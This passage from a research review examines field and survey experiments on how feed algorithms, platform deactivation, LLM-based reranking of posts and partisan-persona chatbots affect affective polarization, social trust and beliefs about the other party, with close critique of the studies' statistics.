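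*Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024) reports that about 48% of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one, and that 17,130 people answered the follow-up survey in April and May. According to the slides, the experiment offered people whole outlets instead of showing them single articles so that the effects would have weeks to develop and participants would be less likely to have the treatment in mind when they answered the survey.

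People offered news outlets from the other side ended up slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered outlets from their own. The difference was about 0.03 SD among everyone who received an offer. Since 48% accepted, this implies an effect of about 0.06 SD among subscribers, or roughly one degree on the feeling thermometer. Their political opinions did not detectably change.

Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets on the opposing political side, even when they had subscribed to them. The treatment was therefore weaker than one would expect from the number of subscriptions. Researchers who work from outside a platform typically have this problem, because they can change what a person follows but don't control which posts the platform shows.

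### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only show what happens when people used to an algorithm lose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a "For you" tab, which an algorithm filled, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the tabs, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study and no say over its publication, and the researchers have released their anonymized data.

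Because the researchers worked independently of X, they were less certain about what participants did. Most participants only reported whether they had kept to their assigned tab, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension record their settings, the figure was 89%. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing.

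Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, measuring the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

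- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7)
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2)
- 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably (1.8 to 13.0)

Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these.

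Neither change affected partisan hostility. The researchers combined affective polarization and party identification into one index. It changed by −0.004 SD when they switched the algorithm on and by 0.002 SD when they switched it off. The reported p-values (0.82 and 0.88) imply margins of error of roughly 0.035 and 0.03 SD. These margins are narrow, but party identification rarely changes, so including it in the index could hide a small change in hostility.

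Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed did not make people detectably more hostile to the other party, which is more surprising given how the two feeds differed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27%. The algorithm favoured conservative posts overall, but it showed both Democrats and Republicans more posts from activists on their own side.

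Gauthier and colleagues suggest why switching the algorithm off changed nothing. People who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts in the chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If Facebook's algorithm had shaped whom people followed over many years, removing it for three months in 2020 would have left much of its influence in place.

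Differences between users might also explain why the effect appeared in only one direction. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than other users. The researchers adjusted for such differences and the pattern remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

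Deactivation experiments pay people to close their accounts for a while, which is the largest change possible. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were happier, knew less about the news and were less polarized on a combined index. The clearest change was in their views on policy. The gap in warmth toward the parties fell by about two degrees, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no change.

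*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, run in 2020 as part of the Meta partnership. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. The effect of deactivation on affective polarization was smaller than in 2018 and not statistically significant.

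Leaving a platform can also worsen relations between groups. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Ašimović and colleagues randomly assigned Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week in July 2019. The week included 11 July, when the country commemorates the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, in which the Bosnian Serb Army killed more than 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Those who deactivated thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

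The harm appeared mainly among people whose offline surroundings were ethnically uniform. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) discuss a possible explanation in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*. People who stayed on Facebook may have seen members of other groups express regret for the killings, while people who left probably talked about the war only with members of their own group. For people who rarely meet members of other ethnic groups in person, a feed may be the main, though imperfect, source of contact with them.

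The Bosnian result may not apply elsewhere. *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and found no detectable overall effect on attitudes toward the other group.

During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux and colleagues offered 1,117 of their 2,246 participants €80 to leave Facebook for several weeks. They measured both partisan and social hostility, in case the American and Bosnian results had differed because of the kind of group studied. Neither kind of hostility changed.

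That experiment was less sensitive than it looks. Its designers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an assignment effect of 0.14 SD. But only about 36% of those assigned to leave said they had stopped checking Facebook completely. That figure may understate how many left, because the survey firm was monitoring their accounts and some may have misunderstood the question. If only those people had left, the effect on them would have to be almost 0.4 SD (0.14 ÷ 0.36) to produce an assignment effect of 0.14 SD.

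Researchers also learn little about algorithms from deactivation, because it removes the ranking, the friends, the news and the time spent scrolling all at once. The results depend on what people do instead, too. In the 2018 study, many of those who left consumed more entertainment.

### What a null result means

A null result means that a study could not distinguish the effect from zero, and studies differ in how small an effect they could have detected. Nyhan and colleagues' limit of 0.1 SD is compatible with the 0.03 SD effect that Levy found and with the reduction of about the same size that Stray and colleagues achieved in 2024 with a browser extension that reranked posts. Together, these results suggest that changes to a feed shift partisan hostility by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, if at all.

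Even such small changes could matter if they lasted and reached everyone. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The 1.5-degree reduction they found equals two and a half years of that growth.

The treatments may also have changed too little of the content that makes people hostile. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the typical Facebook user saw. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment removed 51 like-minded posts a day from each participant's feed. If the same share of those posts was political, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. Uncivil posts fell by just over one a day. A typical user also hears about politics from television, friends and other websites, which the experiment did not change.

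This explanation works less well for the chronological feed, which removed almost half of uncivil content. But that feed also showed more untrustworthy content, and the two changes may have cancelled out. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the result depends on which posts are available to put in order. A chronological feed of friends' original posts would probably be very different from one that also includes groups, pages and reshares.

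Three months may also be too short to change attitudes toward political parties, which are among the most stable that researchers measure. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and if the platform made people hostile in 2014, a better feed in 2020 may not undo it. Nyhan and colleagues compared newer and long-time users and found no difference, but their study could not measure the effects of years of use. They also chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants. The reduction did not lower hostility, but an increase could still raise it.

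The idea that the content of people's feeds has no effect on them has the least support. On X, seeing different content for seven weeks changed users' opinions about Trump and Ukraine. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users felt worse about the other side right after reading tweets picked by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. Such reactions may fade before the next survey or be too weak to change general attitudes that people have held for years.

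None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone. Participants with a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose feeds were algorithmic, and people who post for attention had no reason to write differently because a few thousand volunteers saw a different feed.

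## Experiments that rerank posts with language models

Language models let researchers studying hostility pick out posts by their content and move only those. A platform's own settings are cruder. For example, when Meta demoted posts from like-minded friends, it demoted their holiday photos as well as their political posts. Researchers using language models also don't need the platform's permission, because they change the feed inside the participant's own browser.

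### How a browser extension changes a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used this method on X. They had explained the technique in a guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), and set out the details of the experiment in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Each time a participant opened X's algorithmic feed, the following happened:

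1. X's server sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements.
2. The extension intercepted the batch before the browser displayed it and forwarded it to the researchers' server.
3. A small language model picked out the posts about politics or social issues, which took about half a second.
4. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post.
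5. The server counted the yeses, moved posts accordingly and sent the batch back.
6. The browser displayed the new batch in X's usual design.

The eight questions came from the eight outcomes that Voelkel and colleagues had measured in people, such as hostility toward the other party and support for partisan violence. The researchers classed a post as showing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" if it expressed at least four of them. To demote such a post, they multiplied its position by its score and by ten. A post in third place with a score of five dropped 150 places. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so most would never have reached it.

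These steps added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The control group's posts were also sent out and returned, but in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

Reranking posts with a browser extension has several limits. It works only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, where their feeds stay the same. It also reaches only people willing to install software that monitors their feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a much larger experiment by Stray and colleagues, screened about 255,000 people to get fewer than 10,000 participants. Finally, an extension can only reorder the posts the platform sends, so researchers who want to add posts need their own supply.

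The results also depend on the classifier. Piccardi and colleagues' instructions for spotting "biased evaluation of politicized facts" covered posts that discuss a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. Requiring four of the eight qualities makes the test stricter, but less so than it seems, because hostility, distrust of people, avoidance of the other side and biased treatment of facts tended to occur together. A post could therefore reach four without supporting anything undemocratic, so the posts the researchers moved are probably better described as hostile.

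### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 and kept only those whose feeds had at least 5% political content. The 1,256 people who finished took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension demoted hostile posts in the first experiment (727 people) and added more in the second (529 people), taken from the feeds of other participants with the same politics. Both experiments lasted ten days, with three days of unchanged feeds followed by a week of treatment.

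People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Neither result would be very convincing alone, because both intervals nearly reach zero, but together they are much stronger evidence. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of two results this large, each in the predicted direction, would be about 1 in 3,000.

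Demotion moved an average of 85 posts a day and cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while insertion added only 11 a day and raised exposure by 23%. The effects may have been similar despite this gap because the inserted posts came from the 100 highest-scoring ones available, and so were probably more hostile than average. But the margins of error are also wide enough that the two effects could differ greatly.

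Demand effects probably don't explain these results. About the same share of participants in every group (74% overall) said the extension had not affected their experience of X. Questions placed in the feed showed that demotion made people less angry (by 5.05 points out of 100) and less sad (by 3.68), and that insertion had the opposite effect. The survey after the experiment, which asked about emotions over the previous week, did not detect these differences.

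A week of fewer hostile posts made people a little warmer toward the other party, but not detectably more trusting. The final survey also covered the other seven attitudes, including distrust of people in general and reluctance to have contact with the other party's supporters. None of them changed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

A more targeted and much stronger treatment may explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect and the 2020 Facebook experiments did not. About a third of the posts their participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile.

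### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues wanted to know whether other kinds of reranking would work, and how long the effects would last. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics helped choose three of the entries. The organizers added two simpler algorithms that used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for the two additions. A browser extension applied the five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Two-sevenths of the 9,386 participants were in the control group, and the rest were split evenly among the algorithms.

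The table shows each ranker's effect on an index of affective polarization and on generalized social trust. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Polarization index (SD) | Social trust (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, curiosity, respect, compassion, shared interests or personal experience | −0.015 | +0.025 |
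| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, stereotypes, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042* | +0.097* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut against party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.041 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | +0.078 |
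| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | +0.068 |

The two bridging rankers only reordered the posts the platform had sent. They moved the average post by 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. Challenging Stereotypes used GPT-4o to find surprising posts, such as one about a Democratic politician who opposes reparations or one reporting that Texas produces more solar power than California. It also looked for posts in which a source the user normally agrees with took a position the user would disagree with.

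Diverse Approval used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how valuable and interesting the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed at least a 3 for both. X's Community Notes uses a similar principle, but with ratings from real people. The researchers did not systematically check the model's estimates, so the weak result may be due more to inaccurate estimates than to a flaw in the approach. Add News matched stories to topics the user had recently seen, and took half from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right.

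Stray and colleagues combined all five rankers for their main analysis. Compared with the control group, people with a reranked feed had:

- a polarization index 0.027 SD lower (95% interval roughly 0.003 to 0.051), including a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between their ratings of the two parties
- generalized social trust 1.7 points higher on a 100-point scale
- slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on an index of good and bad experiences
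- 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook, 0.2 minutes less on Reddit and 0.32 minutes more on X.

Reranking did not detectably change participants' empathy with the other side, well-being, knowledge of the news or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. Their own support for partisan violence did not fall either. The estimate was a rise of 0.02 SD, and the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.015 SD.

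### Checking the results

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey. The researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for at least two weeks after sign-up, so people who quit in the first week had never seen a reranked feed, and their departure can't have biased the comparison. It does mean that the results describe people patient enough to keep the extension.

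Later losses matter more because the analysis compares each person's later answers with their own first answers, so someone who answered only the first survey adds no data. About 53% answered at least one later survey, so the findings on attitudes come from roughly 5,000 people. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The treatment and control groups answered at almost the same rate, and Stray and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of each group.

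The final survey also came before the rankers had run for six months. The bridging rankers had been running for about four months and the other three rankers for about three months.

Pooling the rankers makes a small effect easier to detect, and the researchers had committed to it in advance. But the pooled figure averages five quite different treatments, so it doesn't describe the effect of any single ranker a platform might install. All five estimates pointed toward less polarization, but they are not independent, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group. If that group grew more hostile by chance, all five rankers would look good. The differences between the rankers are also too small to show which is best.

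A bigger problem is that the registered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Stray and colleagues report no correction for this. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each outcome. The polarization result, at about 0.02, would fail that test, while the worsening of users' experiences, at about 0.002, would pass. However, four of the five rankers were specifically meant to reduce polarization, so it is reasonable to give that outcome more weight than the other nine.

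The figures for time on the platforms need correcting or explaining. The supplement gives almost exactly the same changes for all five rankers together as for the two bridging rankers alone, although the first calculation includes far more data, so one set is probably a mistake. A simple average of the five separate results gives an increase on X of about 0.13 minutes a day, not 0.32. The plan named total time across all three platforms as the outcome, and that did not change significantly.

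The two figures for the main effect don't seem to match either. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties has an SD of 35 degrees, so a fall of 1.48 degrees is 0.042 SD, more than 50% larger than the 0.027 SD reported for the index. The other part of the index, the gap in comfort with having friends from each party, doesn't explain the difference, because its fall of 0.034 SD is also larger than the figure for the index.

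The likely explanation is how the researchers built the index. They standardized four ratings and averaged them, reversing the two that concerned the other party. An average varies less from person to person than a single rating does. The 0.027 appears to be in units of a single rating's standard deviation, and would be about 0.045 in units of the index's own standard deviation. The two figures are compatible, and the effect is small by either measure. The 1.5-degree figure is less certain than the index result, since its p-value of about 0.06 misses the usual threshold on its own.

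The result for social trust has a different weakness, which is that its direction is uncertain. The plan listed trust as a secondary outcome, to be measured by averaging the general question with one about friends from the other party. Stray and colleagues call the second question a mistake and say that trust rose significantly with or without it. But the scale on their questionnaire runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so a higher number means less trust, and they don't mention reversing it. They probably did, since this is a routine step and they describe the result as a rise in trust, but if they didn't, trust fell.

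### Cooling toward one's own side

About half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling less warm toward their own party. Warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 SD and warmth toward one's own party fell by 0.028 SD, but neither change was significant by itself. If the thermometer ratings moved in the same proportions, people became about 0.7 degrees warmer toward the other party.

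Stray and colleagues compare the Challenge's effect of 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the X figure counts only warmth toward the other party. The comparable figure for the Challenge is 0.7 degrees. Lower exposure may explain much of the difference. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X daily in their browser, and the median participant had it open for 19 minutes a day. In the Challenge, people averaged about eight and a half minutes a day across all three platforms, because the extension did not work on their phones.

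Feeling less warmly toward one's own party could indirectly increase trust in the other party, though the two are different. For example, someone who doubts their own party's account of a disputed election may give the other side's account a fairer hearing. The Challenge did not test this, and participants' answers to its questions about seeing things from the other side's point of view did not improve.

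Social trust is the only outcome in the Challenge based on a direct question about trust, and that question doesn't mention the other party. One of the weekly questions in the feed was a second measure of warmth toward the other side, but it drew only 2,721 answers, fewer than one for every three participants, so the estimate was too imprecise to be of much use. The participants on X had answered such questions about 13 times each.

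The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted these rankers. The rankers would reach phones, users who became less hostile might share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. The experiment could not test these possibilities.

### Feeds and mistaken beliefs about others

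A feed can also affect trust by changing what people believe about others' attitudes. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues studied this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed favoured posts likely to get clicks and replies, as the big platforms' feeds do, and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

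The engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and politics than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that they overestimated this hostility. These users' own posting, liking and sharing did not detectably change.

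Users' beliefs about their network matter for trust because people may take cues from their own side. A Democrat who thinks that most Democrats despise Republicans may hesitate to say anything friendly about one. But the reported effects are on these beliefs, and do not show that users themselves became colder toward the other party or less willing to rely on its supporters.

The engagement-based feed also made people worse at judging how others felt about toxic posts, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Kellogg Insight's version is probably right. Brady explains there that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which could make disapproval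 look more common than it is, and both accounts describe the result as surprising.

The accounts also differ on how the third feed worked. Northwestern says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight reports that it reduced the influence of extreme accounts without judging content. The difference affects what a platform could learn from the study, because demoting toxic posts requires deciding which opinions are acceptable, whereas reducing the influence of a few very vocal accounts does not. Either way, users of the third feed saw less toxic content than users of the engagement-based one, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. In the Challenge, however, reranking made people's experiences slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

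Showing people surprising posts may not be enough to correct their mistaken beliefs. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to make the other side seem less extreme, but its users did not come to see the other side as less supportive of violence. The estimated effect was in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant.

### Running the feed on an open platform

Bluesky lets anyone build a feed that users can choose in the app, so Brady and colleagues did not need a browser extension. Condom-Tibau and colleagues call such studies "open platform field experiments". Bluesky runs on a public set of technical rules, the AT Protocol, which separates people's accounts and posts from the software that displays, ranks and moderates them. Researchers can therefore replace one of these parts without changing the rest of the network. Some have built feeds, and others have modified the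 app to test ways of protecting users from emotional manipulation.

A custom feed avoids several weaknesses of the extension. It works on phones as well as computers. Researchers can choose from all the public posts on the network instead of the few dozen a platform sends, and they don't have to delay the page while a model scores posts. They also know how the comparison feed works because they wrote it, and no company can change it partway through a study, as Meta did with Facebook's algorithm in 2020.

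Researchers can't stop participants from switching to another feed, and Condom-Tibau and colleagues warn that the underlying technology is still changing. A more serious problem is that Bluesky's users lean left, so researchers can learn much more there about how Democrats see Republicans than about how Republicans see Democrats. Its Republican users may also be unusually comfortable around Democrats, since those who aren't would probably use another platform.

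Some members of the Challenge's team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for making feeds on Bluesky and related apps. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the aim is to let users choose, or even create, feeds that encourage better relations. Such feeds would allow much longer experiments, as long as researchers still decide at random who is offered one.

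## Chatbots that speak for or about the other group

A chatbot can answer questions for as long as the user likes, whereas someone who dislikes a post in a reranked feed can rarely ask its author to explain. The chatbot can speak for the other group, for instance by playing an ordinary Republican voter, or about the group, by explaining why a rumour about Jews is false.

Nearly all experiments with chatbots that speak for or about the other group are survey experiments, and they do poorly on the four tests of a field experiment. Participants come from online panels, and many would never start such a chat unpaid. The bot has hidden instructions about whom to represent or what to argue, whereas everyday assistants don't normally pose as members of a group, such as Republicans. The chat takes place inside a questionnaire, and the outcomes are mostly survey answers given a few minutes later.

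A few researchers improved the outcome measures by giving participants choices with real consequences. But the experiments still only show how a bot can affect people who are paid to talk to it. Studies of assistants in everyday use are needed to establish whether anyone would talk to such a bot voluntarily.

### Talking to a simulated opponent

Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans in total. They told a chatbot to answer as a typical supporter of the other party, without scripting its opinions, and called the resulting conversations "synthetic contact".

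The researchers first tested whether people would rather talk to a bot than to a person. They offered 608 participants a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of writing about their own death. Half would talk to a real supporter of the other party and half to a bot representing one. The researchers shortened the writing task each time a participant chose the conversation and lengthened it each time the participant chose the writing, until the two options seemed equally bad. Participants then had to do whatever they had picked in the last round.

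On average, people would write about death for 9.65 minutes to avoid talking to the human but only 5.06 minutes to avoid the bot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant was almost as willing to talk to a person as to a bot. Most of the difference in the averages came from a minority who would write for much longer to avoid a person. The study did not test whether people would also avoid a live stranger from their own party, so some of this minority may simply dislike chatting with strangers.

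Talking with a Republican bot made Democrats feel warmer toward Republicans in a three-arm experiment. The 679 participants, all Democrats, spent ten minutes on one of three activities. Some played a policy researcher and asked a Republican bot about the environment, some debated with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better, and some played the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards they rated Republicans at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 degrees respectively. Ratings in the Republican bot group were 0.58 SD higher than in the pet debate group and 0.59 SD higher than in the game group, so the difference isn't explained by chatting with a machine or passing the time pleasantly.

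The true effect may be smaller than 12 degrees. The researchers excluded people for behavior during the task, such as switching browser tabs too often, which left 198 people in the Republican-bot group and 244 and 237 in the other two. If more impatient or hostile people were removed from the first group, the exclusions would have inflated its average. Participants also gave no rating beforehand. In a study that collected ratings before and after a chat, a bot with the same instructions raised Democrats' warmth toward Republicans by only 5.1 degrees. In a later experiment, 1,104 Democrats also gave both ratings, and the bot raised warmth by 9.75 degrees more than the pet debate did, though it used a newer model and friendlier instructions. Most of that gain had disappeared a week later.

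Lira Luttges and colleagues then tested behaviour. They had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chat for five minutes, either with a bot from the other party about immigration or with the pet-debating bot. Everyone then chose between three minutes with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes of writing about death. Of those who had talked to the political bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others (odds ratio 1.33, 95% interval 1.04 to 1.71).

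This is the best evidence in the series, because participants had to go through with their choice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hearing the other side's views, because the bots' instructions differed in tone as well as topic. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe the bots as differing only in topic, but they told the political bot to be warm, tell stories, ask questions and admit its own side's mistakes, and the pet bot to probe the user's arguments and look for points to dispute. Someone who has just spent five minutes arguing with the pet bot may be less willing to talk to anyone.

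### How an inaccurate bot can correct beliefs

A language model might caricature the other party, and a persuasive caricature could worsen relations between the parties. Lira Luttges and colleagues checked for this in the 500-participant study that collected ratings before and after the chat. They asked participants six questions about green consumption, such as whether they care if products harm the environment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer, and the researchers asked the bots the same questions.

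| Party described | Its supporters' real average | The other party's average guess | The bot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. But the Republican bot was closer to Republicans' actual position (0.65 points away) than the average Democrat's guess was (1.57 points away). A Democrat who moved halfway from that guess to the bot's position would end up at 2.62, which would reduce the error to 1.11 points.

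The Democratic bot's answer of 4.58 was further from the truth than the average Republican's guess of 3.96, but it could still make that guess more accurate. The guess was 0.19 too low. Moving it halfway to the bot's answer gives 4.27, which is only 0.12 too high, though moving it all the way would have made it worse. Individual Republicans' guesses also varied a lot, and those who had guessed far too low could improve the most.

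After the chat, Democrats' average error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points and Republicans' from 0.70 to 0.54. No control group answered the questions twice, so some of the improvement may come from people thinking harder the second time. The bot also exaggerated, so it could only help people whose own picture was less accurate than the bot's, and it would have misled a Democrat who already had an accurate idea of Republicans.

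### Separating the bot's party from its opinions

In ordinary political conversations, people usually agree with members of their own party and disagree with members of the other, so researchers find it hard to tell whether people react to the party or to the disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used bots to separate the two. They had 1,983 American adults pick an issue that mattered to them and write down their position. A bot then introduced itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with that position. It stayed polite throughout the conversation, which lasted up to four exchanges.

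The table compares three of the bots with the fourth, which shared the participant's party and agreed with them. Kim and colleagues chose this bot as the baseline because most political talk is between people who share a party and agree.

| Bot | Gap in warmth toward the two parties (degrees) | Main source of the change | Satisfaction with the chat (1–5) | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | Less warmth toward own party | −0.80 | −0.50 |
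| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | More warmth toward other party | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | More warmth toward other party | −0.71 | −0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that conversations reduce hostility when they defy expectations. In an analysis they had not planned, the two surprising bots (own party disagreeing, other party agreeing) reduced the gap by 2.7 degrees more than the two predictable ones. In the same table, bots from the other party reduced it by 2.6 degrees more than bots from the participant's own party, so hearing from the other side seems to have mattered about as much as surprise.

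The result for the other party's disagreeing bot is doubtful, however, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who correctly recognized which side the bot took. Some participants may have felt warmer because they mistook the bot's politeness for agreement. The other party's agreeing bot had the most dependable effect, which held for both Democrats and Republicans and for both economic and other topics. The disagreeing bot from the participant's own party had a significant effect only among Democrats.

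All these figures are relative to a bot that told people they were right and belonged to the right party. Such a bot may itself make people more partisan, and without a group that had no political conversation, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap this explains. Demand effects are less of a concern because everyone did the same task. The differences in warmth had disappeared a month later.

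People trusted AI less after any of these three conversations than after talking with the flattering baseline bot, and they trusted it least after talking with the two surprising bots. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such bots, since a company that cares about satisfied users would have little reason to offer the one that reduced hostility most. But this trust measure was not part of the registered plan, and the baseline bot could have raised trust instead of the others lowering it.

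Participants were also less willing to have more such conversations, but this finding is hard to interpret. The researchers asked each person about future discussions with the party their bot had represented, Republican or Democratic. A preference for talking to one's own side would produce much of the difference even if the chats had no effect.

### Listening, persuading and taking sides

A bot's tone matters more for feelings than for opinions, according to two experiments with 1,035 American adults. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel had participants chat with a bot about the one of four issues on which their view was most extreme. The bot always argued against that view, but its style varied. A blunt version avoided any sign of openness, a receptive version hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's view,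 and a listening version also asked questions and paraphrased. A control group talked to a bot about firefighters. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Counterarguments from either bot made views less extreme. Compared with the firefighter chat, the shift was 0.27 SD with the receptive bot and 0.28 SD with the blunt one. In the first experiment, the receptive bot left people 0.55 SD warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the blunt bot did, but no warmer than the firefighter chat did. This implies that the blunt bot made people colder.

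Opinions can also become more moderate without any visible change in how people feel about their opponents. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told GPT-4o to persuade people toward the middle option on a seven-point question about American support for Ukraine. Among 811 participants, none of whom had chosen the middle option at the start, the bot reduced the average distance from it by 0.39 points more than a control bot did. Most people kept their original answer. The persuading bot improved participants' reported understanding of their opponents, but not how much they liked those opponents or how similar they thought their opponents' moral values were to their own.

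Walter calls the control bot neutral, but its instructions were to make people "feel validated" and leave with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". This probably didn't exaggerate the persuading bot's effect by hardening the control group's views, since the gap between liberals and conservatives stayed the same in that group while it fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points among people who talked to the persuading bot. But the instructions may explain why participants trusted and enjoyed the persuading bot less than the control bot, as happened with the bots that defied expectations.

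In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared three methods of persuasion with 838 participants. Some talked to the bot. Others talked to a participant from the opposite side of the issue, who could earn a $1 bonus by moving them toward the middle. The rest read the list of arguments that Walter had given to both the bot and the human persuaders. The three methods did not differ significantly in their effect. The list produced the largest shift, and the shift after talking to a human was too small to distinguish from zero.

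The experiment had no untreated group, and Walter had again excluded everyone who chose the middle option. Because people's answers vary a little from one moment to the next, participants who start away from the middle will tend to give answers closer to it the next time, even if nobody persuades them. This makes the size of each shift uncertain, but the comparison among the three methods is sound.

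No method had a significant effect on how much of a dollar people gave to someone with an opposing opinion. The survey also included a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people do well together only if neither exploits the other. It would have come closer to measuring trust than anything else in the study, but a programming error made the results unusable.

A bot can also serve as a debate opponent. Teachers often make students argue against their own opinion, hoping they will persuade themselves. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested this with 469 people who argued with a bot and 58 who wrote an essay instead. They told recruits they were collecting data to train AI, which made the study's real purpose harder to guess.

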